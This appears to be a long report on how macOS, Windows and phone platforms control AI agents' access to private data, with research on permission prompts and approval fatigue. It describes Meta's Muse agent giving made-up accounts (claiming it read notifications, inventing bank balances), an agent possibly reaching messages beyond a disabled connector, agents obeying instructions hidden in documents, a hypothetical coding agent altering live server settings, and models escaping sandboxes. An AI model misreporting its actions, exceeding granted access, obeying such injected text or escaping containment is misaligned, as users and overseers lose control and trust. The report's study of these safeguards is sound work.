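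Meta said that users had agreed to this. A spokesperson quoted in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) said that Mac users must allow both accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice in the settings. But after Muse reminded a Meta employee on her phone to answer a Signal message from her sister, the employee wrote that she did not recall being asked about access to other apps. Permissions on a phone differ from those on a Mac, but her complaint shows that even people who work for the company that makes an agent can be unsure what they have allowed.

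Ma also reports that Muse made up some of its alarming messages. In a chat about fishing weather, it gave an employee balances for two of his bank accounts. A member of Meta's AI team explained such messages as hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. A private detail in an agent's reply is therefore weak evidence that the agent has read any private data. The evidence is much stronger if the detail is correct and would have been hard to guess.

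### The dispute over Jason Aten's messages

Meta released Muse in September 2026, and by late November people had downloaded it more than ten million times. Within weeks of the release, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had cited a private thread from Apple's Messages app, which he had not let it read. He alleged that it had uploaded his Messages database without permission.

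Andy Stone, a Meta vice president, replied that the company did not believe Muse had done this without the user's consent. He said that Muse can read messages only if both Full Disk Access, in the Mac's settings, and a Messages connector, in Muse's own settings, are switched on. The Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle objected that Full Disk Access alone makes the files readable.

The macOS part of the story is fairly well established. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes an experiment with Micro.blog, his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs without a sandbox. He added code that tried to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked it because the app did not have Full Disk Access. He then had the app send commands to Terminal, in case Terminal had the permission and could fetch the database for it. This triggered a prompt for permission to control Terminal, a prompt that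 he thought Aten would have noticed.

Jeff Johnson, whom Tsai quotes, recorded Muse's first run on a virtual Mac. Muse opened the Full Disk Access page, where the user has to grant the permission by hand. Johnson argued that reading the database without the permission would require a serious, unknown flaw in macOS, and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Tsai thinks so too, but more charitably suggests that Muse asked for the permission and that Aten either forgot granting it or did not understand what he was doing.

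Muse's answers did not help explain what had happened. It first told Aten that it had read his notifications, which Reece says was clearly made up.

It is unclear what Aten did and when. He says he explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found the connector switched on. Heer reads a follow-up column as suggesting that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards, although Aten never quite says so. Heer adds that if this is right, macOS itself may have a security problem.

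*Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* reproduces an account of a partial precedent, a bug that let apps keep reading the Mail folder after the user had revoked Full Disk Access. The person who found the bug reported it to Apple in September 2023. Apple asked for videos and code, then closed the case some months later, saying it could not identify a security issue. Nobody has shown that the same thing happened to Aten, and there is a simpler explanation. Muse may have copied the messages while it had access, as his claim about an upload implies, and turning the permission off would not have removed the copy.

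Aten probably did grant Full Disk Access. Meta could still be at fault, because Aten also complained about the connector, and Reece's experiment can't show whether that complaint is justified.

Stone and Wardle may both have been right, since they were describing different limits. macOS enforces the limit on Full Disk Access, but only the app enforces the connector's limit, just as a coding agent enforces its own approval settings. If the user has granted Full Disk Access and the connector then fails, or an update resets it, macOS will not intervene.

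This distinction matters more for an agent than for most apps. A connector can control the route the developer built for reading messages, but an agent that can also open files or run commands may have other routes to the same database, and the developer has to block each one. A person who sees "Messages: off" in an agent's settings is relying on the developer's promise, which may well be sincere.

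Users also have no good way to check whether an app keeps such a promise. Tsai complains that macOS does not show what an app did with Full Disk Access, so he would never know if an app asked for the permission to read mail and used it for something else. Without such a record, the Aten dispute was between one man's memory and a company's description of its product. Reece expected many people to side with Aten regardless of the technical evidence, because of Meta's history of privacy violations.

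### Apple's announcement in October

On 2 October 2026, a few days after Aten's column, Apple published a short notice to developers, which Gruber and Heer both reproduce. Apple wrote that Full Disk Access largely bypasses its privacy controls so that backup apps can work, and that some developers were using it in ways that could expose everything on a user's system without the user's full knowledge. It added that access to messages also affects the people the user writes to, who have not agreed to it. Apple said that granting the permission would in future require "very explicit user action", and that the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous.

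The notice named no company, but Gruber and Heer took it as a response to Muse. It also gave no details, which worried people who depend on the permission. Gruber feared having to authorise several of his apps every time they did something. Heer wondered whether Apple meant to reserve Full Disk Access for backup programs. Dave Nanian, who develops the backup program SuperDuper, called the news ominous and said the permission was already hard enough to turn on. Ben Lovejoy of the Apple news site 9to5Mac warned Apple not to repeat the screen-recording reminders of macOS 15, which came every week and after every restart.

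Tsai expected little more than a scarier warning. He thought the warning might lead fewer people to grant the permission, or at least shift the blame to them if they regretted it, but it would not help someone who wanted an agent to read only her mail. He said Apple was offering users of a competing product only the option of sharing everything, and then discouraging them from taking it.

The number of users affected is unknown. Gruber imagined customers queuing at Apple's shops to complain about agents, but admitted he was guessing and asked Apple's retail staff to write to him. The case for acting did not really depend on the number, though. Tsai points out that developers had reported the faults of Full Disk Access since its introduction, and Apple had left it almost unchanged for eight years.

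### How permission works in the second beta

Apple released the first test version of macOS 27.3 by early November and the second, beta 2, on 16 November. With beta 2 it published the details. The procedure for granting Full Disk Access, as Tsai describes it, now runs like this:

1. The user opens the Full Disk Access page in the settings, clicks a plus button and finds the app on her disk. In earlier versions, an app that had tried to open a protected folder was usually in the list already, so she only had to flip a switch. That no longer seems to happen, and she can't drag the app into the list either.
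2. macOS offers a choice, with "Choose Folders" as the default button. If she takes it, she selects particular protected folders and the app gets only those.
3. If she wants to open the whole disk, she clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead. macOS then lists the types of data that the app could reach, and she has to click a red OK button for each of them.
4. The button that turns on Full Disk Access starts working only after she has confirmed every type. She clicks it, enters her password and confirms the change.
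5. From then on, the Files & Folders settings permanently show a red stop sign next to the app. Viticci reports that a list in the menu bar also names the apps that have Full Disk Access.

Apple also split Device Control and Data Access in two. The Accessibility setting is now only for assistive technology, such as screen readers and voice control. All other software that operates other apps, including AI agents, comes under a new setting called System & App Protection Override. There the user can choose which apps an agent may control, for example allowing Mail but not Messages. She can also make the agent ask every time. If she bypasses the protections instead, the agent gets the full control described above, including access to every window and keystroke.

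An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app is controlling another through this setting. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testers disliked the indicator because they could not dismiss it. One of them was tired of seeing it for window managers, small utilities that arrange windows on the screen and need the permission all day. Viticci mentions a typed command that apparently turns it off. The complaint matters because an indicator that is nearly always on for harmless utilities will not stand out when an agent triggers it.

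Apple avoids breaking a lot of working software by keeping earlier permissions in force and letting makers of backup and assistive software apply to keep the old procedure. But the people whose situation prompted the redesign, who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September without understanding it, won't see the new warnings unless they remove the permission and grant it again. If the menu-bar list includes old permissions, it may be the only part of the redesign that affects them.

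### What developers made of it

Several of the people who had been worried in October were relieved. Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, said the changes gave users more control over their Macs and thought the design was much more carefully thought out than the old settings. Nanian found that SuperDuper still worked. Viticci, who had feared that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access, concluded that the new system was better. Experts could still give an agent access to everything by clicking through a few extra screens, and everyone else would have a way to limit its access.

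Viticci even thought the controls might lead more people to use agents from companies such as Meta and OpenAI, because someone who doesn't trust the developer could limit the agent to a few places. That depends on the companies cooperating, since an agent built to expect full access might refuse to work until the user grants it. Viticci also had some sympathy with the complaint that Siri AI has comparable access without going through the same steps.

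The default button is probably the most valuable change. Before, the only choice was to grant everything. Now the easiest choice is a narrower permission, and going beyond it takes extra effort. A user hurrying through an agent's setup is therefore more likely to end up with limits, whether or not she has read the warnings.

Tsai's main objection was that in beta 2 an app could not specify to macOS which folders it needed or detect which ones the user had selected. Developers had to write instructions telling users to open the settings, which folders to look for and what confirmation buttons to expect. This made the process even longer than before. Apple advises users who are unsure which folders to choose to contact the app's developer.

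This arrangement gives the decision to the user, although the developer has most of the information. A person setting up an agent knows she wants it to find an old message from her sister, but she is unlikely to know that the message is stored in the Messages folder inside the Library folder, which most people never open.

The developer Kevin Grant doubted that any app would handle every combination of permissions correctly, or that users would understand what their choices meant. An app that can use ten folders, each allowed or denied separately, has 1,024 possible sets of permissions. Grant wanted the app to propose the combination it required, ideally just one, and macOS to present that in plain language. Developers would be tempted to request everything, but users could see an excessive request and refuse it.

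Tsai also asked for a read-only option. As a user, he is happier to share data with an app that can't damage it, and as a developer, he doesn't want to frighten people by asking for more access than he needs. This would be a clear improvement for SetShot or a search tool. It would do less about the main worry with Muse, that private messages leave the computer, because an app needs only read access to send them elsewhere. Tsai worries less about this because he uses a separate program to block most of his apps from the network, something few Mac users do. A read-only grant would still stop agents from editing or deleting data, which they sometimes do by mistake.

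The settings don't always work reliably, and finer controls add more settings that can fail. On Tsai's test Mac, several copies of one app appeared as separate entries that he could not tell apart, and when he removed one, the others disappeared too. His customers still report that apps they add for Full Disk Access don't appear in the list. Typed commands sometimes fix this. When they don't, the user may have to restart in a special mode with a core protection switched off, and in the worst cases reinstall macOS. Another developer, Ron Elemans, found that beta 2 had broken one of Apple's own methods for keeping track of database files, and he could not tell whether Apple had intended that.

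### Private Folders in the third beta

Beta 3 added prompts for particular folders, under the name Private Folders. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* (2026) had described the idea as a proposal on 9 November, a week before beta 2. Neto's *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the prompts, relying on screenshots that an X user posted on 3 December.

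When an app requests access to the folder that holds the user's mail or messages, macOS displays a window warning that the app is asking to bypass the system's protections and will be able to read, delete, change and export everything in the folder. The window also shows the number of emails or messages there, the date of the oldest, and a notice that the app will be able to read future messages. Network drives and removable disks have their own prompts.

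The numbers show users how much data they are sharing, which older prompts did not. A user asked to allow "access to Messages" might think only of the few conversations at the top of the screen. A prompt that shows 60,000 messages going back to 2014, to take an invented example, makes clear that the user is handing over twelve years of correspondence. Neto expects this to help people decide more carefully, which is plausible but so far only an expectation.

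However, the count doesn't show how sensitive the messages are. Someone with 200 messages, one of them from her doctor, may have more to lose than someone with 60,000 delivery notices. The reminder about future messages is as useful as the count, because users might otherwise assume they are sharing only what is in the folder today.

Beta 3 also seems to address the complaint that apps could not request what they needed. Pandey describes Private Folders as a way for apps to request specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. A mail filter could then request only mail. Users would no longer need to know where macOS stores it, and the warning would come from Apple rather than the app's own instructions. This would also reduce Grant's problem, since each app would request only the few folders it uses, although users could still agree to one and refuse another.

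The warning that an app can delete and change everything in the folder suggests that there is still no read-only choice. The user also can't limit the grant to last month's messages or to one conversation, so an agent that needs a single address from a thread still gets the whole archive. Nothing in the descriptions of the prompt suggests that macOS will later show which messages the app opened, a record that would have helped to settle Aten's case.

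Apple may still change some of this before release. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Includes an Important Security Fix* (2026) reported in early November that the public version was not expected until December, and on 6 December Neto still described the prompts as part of a beta. Until the final version arrives, most Mac users have the older, all-or-nothing permission.

Even in its finished form, a folder prompt will cover only one of the two ways an agent can read someone's messages. Suppose a user sees the count and refuses the agent access to the Messages folder. If she has let the agent bypass the protections on controlling other apps, it can still open Messages and read whatever is on the screen. To keep the agent out, she also has to leave Messages off the list of apps it may control and refuse it screen recording. These three choices are in different parts of the settings, although they look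 to her like one question.

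## Separate accounts and folder consent on Windows, and assistants on phones

The controls Apple is testing in macOS 27.3 restrict what an agent can access while it runs in the user's account. Microsoft instead announced in October 2025 that agents on Windows would get their own accounts, as a second person using the computer would.

Windows treats the agent as another user, so the file permissions already built into Windows apply to it. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares giving an agent access to files with sharing them with family or coworkers on the same device.

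### What a separate account changes

The first agent to use this design was Copilot Actions, an experimental feature of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It operates apps by clicking, typing and scrolling. According to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025), the feature began rolling out on 17 November to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. It works in an "agent workspace", a second Windows session with its own desktop, so the user can do other things while it runs.

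Any program that the agent opens there also runs under the agent's account. Windows can therefore distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, whereas macOS attributes a coding agent's requests to Terminal. Microsoft also wants agents to keep logs that Windows can verify with a tamper-evident record. But it lists this as a principle, not as a feature of the preview, so users may not yet be able to look up which files an agent opened.

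The account limits the agent even before any prompt appears. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the preview, explains that agent accounts have limited access to the user's profile, the folder that holds her personal files and much of her apps' data. That folder includes browser data and, usually, files of cloud keys like the one Alpert worried about, which macOS leaves unguarded. The agent's account can't normally open either.

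From the start, the agent can also use any app installed for all users of the computer and read any folder open to every signed-in user, such as the public folders. Folders on a second drive often have similar permissions. Someone who moved her photo archive there to save space may have given the agent access to it, and Windows won't show her a prompt about it.

The separation also makes the agent less useful. An app that opens under the agent's account presumably starts with the agent's settings, so a mail program would open without the user's mailbox. Because Windows treats the agent's account as a second user, people who shut down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC," which Microsoft lists as a known issue.

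### From the settings switch to an open file

Suppose a user wants Copilot Actions to find last year's insurance letter in her Documents folder. In test versions from December 2025 onwards, the sequence is roughly this:

1. She signs in as an administrator and turns on "Experimental agentic features" in the settings. The switch is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. It then applies to everyone who uses the computer.
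2. Windows can now create an account and a workspace for the agent. The account is a standard one, without administrator rights.
3. She describes the task to Copilot, and the agent starts work in its own session.
4. The agent requests access to Documents. Its account has no right to the folder, so Windows displays a prompt asking whether to share files with it.
5. If she agrees, the agent can read and change files in Documents. It gets the same access to Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.
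6. The agent opens the letter. She can watch its progress and take over at any time, and Copilot may ask for her approval again before a step it treats as sensitive.

Windows shows the agent's access in a folder's ordinary security settings. This is an advantage over the Mac, where access by intent does not appear in the settings. The extra approval in the last step is weaker protection because it comes from Copilot and because Microsoft says only that Copilot "may" ask.

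### All six folders or none

Microsoft did not originally plan a prompt for the six folders. In October 2025, it wrote that during the preview the agent would have access to folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, and would need the user's authorisation only for data elsewhere. Windows Latest, a news site, drew attention to this and to Microsoft's admission in the same documentation that agents can hallucinate and follow malicious instructions hidden in documents.

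After the site asked for a statement, Microsoft updated its support page on 5 December to say that Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests files in the six folders. This looks more like a change of design than a clarification, which is how Windows Latest treated it. Microsoft had clearly announced in October that the agent would have access, and the prompt exists only in test versions from build 26100.7344 onwards. Before that build, users had to switch the whole feature off to keep agents out of the folders.

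Each agent now has its own settings page with three choices for files: "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow". An answer for Copilot doesn't apply to another agent, such as Microsoft's Researcher. The prompt that Windows Latest saw offered "Not now" instead of "Never allow", so a user who wanted to refuse permanently apparently had to find the settings page. Microsoft doesn't specify whether "every time" means every file, every task or every session.

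The user can't grant access to individual folders. This is the weakest part of the design because the six folders hold very different things. Someone who wants an agent to sort her holiday pictures must also let it read and change the tax returns in Documents. The macOS 27.3 test versions let users choose individual folders. Under Microsoft's own principles, agent privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but permanent access to all six folders meets none of these criteria, though Microsoft promised more granular controls before general release.

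A careful user can get around the problem by choosing "Never allow", copying the pictures into a separate folder and sharing that folder with the agent's account, as she would with another person. The agent then gets only the pictures she selected. But few people will do this when they can click a button in the prompt and have the task work at once.

### Connectors and the cloud

An agent can also reach an app's data through a connector, a small program that lets agents use some of the app's functions. Windows connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to tools and data. Developers add connectors to a registry in Windows, and Windows prompts the user for permission before letting an agent run one.

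Windows Latest published a settings page with connectors for File Explorer and the Settings app. The user can set each connector separately for each agent, with the same three choices: always, only when she agrees, or never. This gives her finer control over connectors than over files, where one choice covers both Music and Documents. Connectors run in the agent workspace by default, so its limits should apply to them too.

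The same page lists Copilot's links to the online storage services OneDrive and Google Drive, also under "Connectors". Many Windows PCs back up Documents, Desktop and Pictures to OneDrive, so if a user refuses Copilot the six folders but leaves OneDrive connected, Copilot could still read the same letter from the online copy. As with Messages on the Mac, she has to make what seems to her a single choice in more than one place.

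### What Microsoft had released by late 2026

In December 2025, Microsoft's support page described the agent setting as a preview. The company has since reorganised Copilot. Windows Central's *Windows 11 Ask Copilot Taskbar feature removed* reports that in August Microsoft withdrew a test version of Copilot on the taskbar while merging its consumer and work apps. It is unclear whether Copilot Actions still exists in its original form. *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, an October tutorial on a Windows forum, describes a setting that lets another Microsoft agent, Copilot Cowork, act for the user automatically.

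Microsoft has also released a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), for other companies' agents. MXC limits the files and network addresses that an agent, or only the code it writes, can use. Microsoft introduced it as an early preview in June 2026 (*Windows platform security for AI agents*) and announced its general release in October (*Microsoft Execution Containers*).

The October post gives the example of a developer asking a coding agent to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's code, and it may need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs. It might then decide that the quickest way to finish is to change that configuration, which could break the site. With MXC, the developer can let the agent read the configuration but not change it. Windows enforces this rule whatever the agent decides, and the agent can't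 alter it.

A separate account is now only one of the options. Session isolation, as Microsoft calls it, gives the agent its own account, desktop, clipboard and input devices. The separate clipboard is valuable because any ordinary Windows program can read what the user has copied in her session. Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which seems to exclude agents that work by clicking through apps.

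Process isolation is lighter. It runs the agent's code in the user's own environment but limits it to the files and network addresses that its policy allows. It suits coding agents, because developers want them to respond quickly, and GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a similar arrangement in which the agent runs in the user's session and Windows can tag its processes to show which actions the agent took. Microsoft plans a stronger kind of isolation, based on small virtual machines, partly because language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

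Under MXC, the agent's developer or a company's administrator gives permission instead of the user, by writing a policy in advance, and the user may never see a prompt. The policy can be too loose, because a developer who wants an agent to succeed at every task has a reason to allow more access than it needs.

Companies can add their own limits. In October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft would "soon" let administrators manage the containers through Intune, its service for configuring employees' computers. By 20 November, Nair (2026) was describing the containment policies to administrators in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*. People using agents at home have no administrator to check the developer's choices, so the old folder prompt, though crude, gives them a decision that MXC alone does not.

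### Recall: one consent for continuous recording

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search the screenshots for something she remembers seeing, such as a recipe or a contract. Windows itself does the recording, so no app makes a request that could trigger a permission prompt.

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. In the first design, the whole database was unencrypted and any app on the computer could have extracted it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. A malicious program could have taken months of screen activity that Windows had already recorded. Critics also objected that Recall would be on by default and would store messages from people who had never agreed to it. Microsoft withdrew the feature before its planned release and rebuilt its security.

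The version that Microsoft released in April 2025 records nothing until the user opts in. Windows encrypts the pictures and requires a fresh sign-in, normally by face or fingerprint, before it shows them. The user can exclude particular apps and websites, and a filter tries to leave out passwords, card numbers and similar data. The filter can look for information with a recognisable form, but it isn't designed to catch private information without one, such as a friend's account of her divorce in a chat window.

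The sign-in protects the archive from someone who sits down at an unlocked PC, but it seems to have done less to stop software. The BL:UF reports that a researcher who had broken the original version got into the rebuilt one about a year after its release, using only an ordinary Windows login and without breaking the encryption. Microsoft replied that this was not a security bypass and that Recall was working as designed. That answer relies on the old rule that a program has its user's rights, which permission prompts were meant to restrict.

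Opting in to Recall once lets Windows take pictures of nearly everything that appears on the screen from then on. At one picture every five seconds, an eight-hour day could produce up to 5,760. The user can't judge what she is agreeing to, because most of the content doesn't exist yet and other people will write much of it. Signing in again only controls who can look at the pictures, so it doesn't renew her consent to Windows taking them.

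Some developers decided that the user's consent was not enough. In May 2025, Signal made its Windows app mark its window as copyright-protected by default, which leaves the window blank in screenshots, including Recall's. Signal complained that Microsoft had given it no better way to keep messages out of Recall, and warned that the setting could interfere with screen readers. Users who want Recall to remember their Signal chats can turn the setting off.

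Microsoft is now testing a much narrower tool than Recall. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes an app that saves only the content a user selects and lets her search it later, without recording the screen automatically. Because the user chooses each item, this is a case of user intent. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*, which calls the app Context Vault, quotes someone who had "literally never in my life wanted" such a tool. The narrower design also gives up Recall's main attraction, which was finding things the user hadn't thought to save.

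### Two ways into another app's data on a phone

Phones have always isolated apps from one another more strictly than computers have. An assistant on a phone usually can't open another app's files, so it has to use functions that app offers or read what it displays.

Apple's App Intents and Google's AppFunctions let apps offer functions that an assistant can call. The developer of a notes app, for example, can declare one function that searches notes and another that creates them, with a description of each. When the user asks about their boiler, the assistant calls the search function and the app returns only the matching notes. This access is much narrower than a folder permission, because the app selects the relevant notes before the assistant sees anything.

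It also lets the app's developer limit what an assistant can read. If a bank's app offers no function for reading balances, the assistant can't get them this way, even if the customer would agree. The platform vendor decides which assistants may call the functions. When Google introduced AppFunctions with Android 16 in 2025, an assistant needed a special system permission to use them, which an ordinary app could not obtain by asking the user.

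App Intents lets a developer request confirmation during an action and require the user to unlock the phone first. It is less clear how far the system itself guards against risky actions. In the Apple forum thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer noted that Siri AI can now act across apps and that Apple had shown its Passwords app changing credentials for the user. The developer asked whether an app could declare how risky an action is and have the system respect that, and whether Apple supports a record of what Siri AI has done. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested the main forums. If apps have to keep their own records, a user whose assistant works across ten apps could have no complete history of what it did.

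An assistant that reads the screen can work with nearly any app, without support from the app's developer. On Android, an accessibility service can read the text in other apps' windows and press their buttons. The user has to turn the service on in the settings, where Android warns her that it will be able to view and control the screen. A phone maker can also build its own assistant into the system, with privileges that an app from a store can't get. An assistant that reads the screen also sees whatever else is in the window, so when it checks a delivery time in a chat, it may read the messages above it.

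Apps can also limit what an assistant can read from the screen. An Android app can mark a window as secure so that it appears blank in screenshots, as banking apps commonly do. Accessibility services can still read the window's text, but since Android 14 developers have been able to hide particular items from services that don't declare themselves as tools for disabled people. An assistant may therefore fail even though its user has granted every permission it requested.

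A bank has a good reason to use this setting, because criminals use the same accessibility permission to empty accounts. A shop could use the setting to stop a customer's assistant from comparing its prices. Android can't distinguish between these motives, and the customer sees the same failure in both cases.

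## How people answer prompts, and what an assistant does to their number

Windows lets a user choose whether an agent must ask for access to her files every time or only once, and test versions of macOS 27.3 offer a similar choice for agents that control other apps. Which setting protects her better depends on how she answers the prompts and whether she still reads them after seeing many. Researchers have studied how people respond to permission prompts since about 2011, mostly on Android phones, because they can modify Android to record what apps do. Studies of AI agents' prompts are much newer, and many concern programmers.

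### Permissions that few people read

Before installing an app, Android users originally saw a list of what it would be able to do and could either accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues reported how people used that list. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop, without telling those 25 that the study was about security.

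In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People often exaggerate their caution in surveys, but the coffee-shop study gave almost the same figure. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could judge, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the list existed. Three of those who didn't look said they used to. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

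The survey also tested whether people understood the permissions, and only 8 of 302 got all three multiple-choice questions right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of all answers were at least partly right. Some of the mistakes would matter a lot in practice. Of the 77 people who answered one question about permission to read text messages, 30 thought it covered email too.

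Google later replaced the list with separate prompts that appear while an app is running. These are much harder to overlook, so the 17% figure doesn't apply to them. Felt and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the people they watched knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well. They suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing app reviews. Reviews would probably work less well for an AI agent, because it may read quite different things for each user.

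### How often apps read private data

When a system asks only on first use, a user rarely knows how many later uses her answer will cover. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues measured this by modifying Android to log every request for a protected resource. They lent phones running this version to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week.

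The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Most were harmless, such as checking for a network connection. About 75% came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

The researchers then looked only at permissions that earlier researchers had identified as deserving a prompt, chiefly those for location, browsing history and text messages. Apps used these permissions to obtain sensitive data about 5,100 times per person per day, or 213 times an hour. Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that a phone could not reasonably prompt the user each time. They also rejected prompting only on first use, because someone may agree to a request that makes sense at the time and then be surprised when the app keeps accessing the data in other situations.

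The phones took screenshots at random moments when apps used these permissions. At the end of the week, participants reviewed 423 of these requests and said whether they would have blocked them. They would have blocked 35%, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. In about half of these cases, the data seemed to them unrelated to what the app did, as when one participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

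Refusing had no consequences in this study, because the week was over and no app would stop working. The 35% is therefore better evidence of what people disliked than of what they would have refused on their own phones.

### What people refuse on their own phones

For *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) had 1,719 people in ten countries and territories install a research app for 30 days, between November 2019 and May 2020. The app logged 36,152 real permission decisions and followed some of them with a short survey.

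People refused 16.7% of permission prompts. They refused 30% of requests for the microphone but only 12% of requests for storage. Refusal rates also varied by place, from 12% in the United States to about 33% in Hong Kong.

Most people gave sensible reasons for agreeing, such as wanting a feature that needed the permission or trusting the developer. Fewer said they just wanted the prompt to go away. These reasons are self-reported, but people's decisions were consistent with them. They refused 26.9% of unexpected requests and 12.2% of expected ones.

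People refused permission requests less than half as often when the app explained the request beforehand (7.1% of the time, compared with 15.4% when it didn't). The difference remained after controlling for the type of permission and for differences between people and between apps.

In the study, people who got explanations agreed more often, but this does not show that they decided better or that every prompt should come with an explanation. Cao and colleagues did not measure the quality of the explanations, and they cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which many of the stated purposes were wrong. AI agents make this more worrying, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any request, even an unnecessary one.

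The participants may have been less cautious than most people. To take part, they had to give a research app accessibility access to their phones for a month, which probably put off anyone who was very careful about permissions.

The study also shows that phones seldom display permission prompts. The participants made about 21 decisions each in 30 days, including changes in the settings, which is less than one a day. Someone who gets so few prompts has time to think about each one, so the results are little evidence of how the same person would respond to a hundred prompts a day.

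### Asking again in macOS Sequoia

People seldom revoke a permission after granting it. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of developers and ordinary users, reports that 57.9% of the ordinary users had never removed one. They saw no reason to, didn't know how, or had never thought about it. Yet in about a quarter of the cases where Cao's participants granted a permission, they said they would rather have granted it temporarily.

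In August 2024, test versions of macOS 15 Sequoia required people to confirm every week that their screen-recording apps should keep their access. According to iDrop News' *Is macOS Sequoia's Privacy Focus Becoming Overbearing?*, Apple told developers that this was intentional, and it seemed to want to catch apps that people had used once or twice and forgotten.

The reminders annoyed people who remembered granting the permission. The technology writer Jason Snell had to confirm permission for an app he had used since the early 1990s, and compared the reminders to "a subscription you didn't buy and can't cancel." He warned of "dialog fatigue", in which people agree to any prompt just to dismiss it. Apple made the reminders monthly in the sixth test version. iDrop News reports that new entitlements might let some apps avoid the reminders with Apple's approval.

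Monthly reminders seem a reasonable compromise for an app that occasionally records the screen. But Snell gets the same reminders about an old favourite as he would about an app he had tried once and forgotten. Apple could fix that by asking only about apps the user hasn't opened for a while, although that wouldn't help with an assistant that runs all day. An assistant's user needs to reconsider what it reads, and asking whether she still wants it running is a poor way to prompt that.

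### Habituation

Snell's "dialog fatigue" is close to what psychologists call habituation, a decline in attention to something a person sees repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

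Most laboratory studies of habituation show people many warnings in a single session, which is unlike ordinary life. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two longer experiments. In the first, the researchers scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over five working days. Attention fell during each session and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week.

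The second experiment measured what people did. Over three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule, and they knew they might lose course credit if they broke it too often.

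At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. Each student saw about five permission screens a day, or 71 in all. By the end, those who always saw the same design rejected only 55%. A second group saw a design that kept changing, with new colours, symbols and animations, and still rejected 76%.

The fall from 87% to 55% is striking because the students knew exactly what to look for, and more than a third of the screens contained it. A person supervising an AI agent has no list of what to look for and may go days without seeing a request she should refuse. On the other hand, the students were doing a repetitive task for credit and may have cared less than they would about their own messages.

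Varying the prompt's design clearly helped, but operating systems can't rely on it too heavily, because people recognise a genuine system prompt partly by its familiar look. A prompt that looks different every time may be easier for a malicious app to imitate.

### Approval rates for coding agents

Users have to answer more permission prompts for AI agents than for phone apps. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain that an agent works out during the task which data it needs, so its developer can't list all of that data when the user installs the agent. A single request may also need several pieces of data, each of which could trigger a prompt.

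In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. The agents tended either to ask for permission very often or to have a language model review actions, a process users could barely see or control. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, the researchers had to approve every action covered by a permission rule and found no way to approve any in advance.

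The best-known approval rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

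A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object to some things. But developers often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because the plan is dangerous.

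A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. When the command appeared early in a session, about 17% of testers refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

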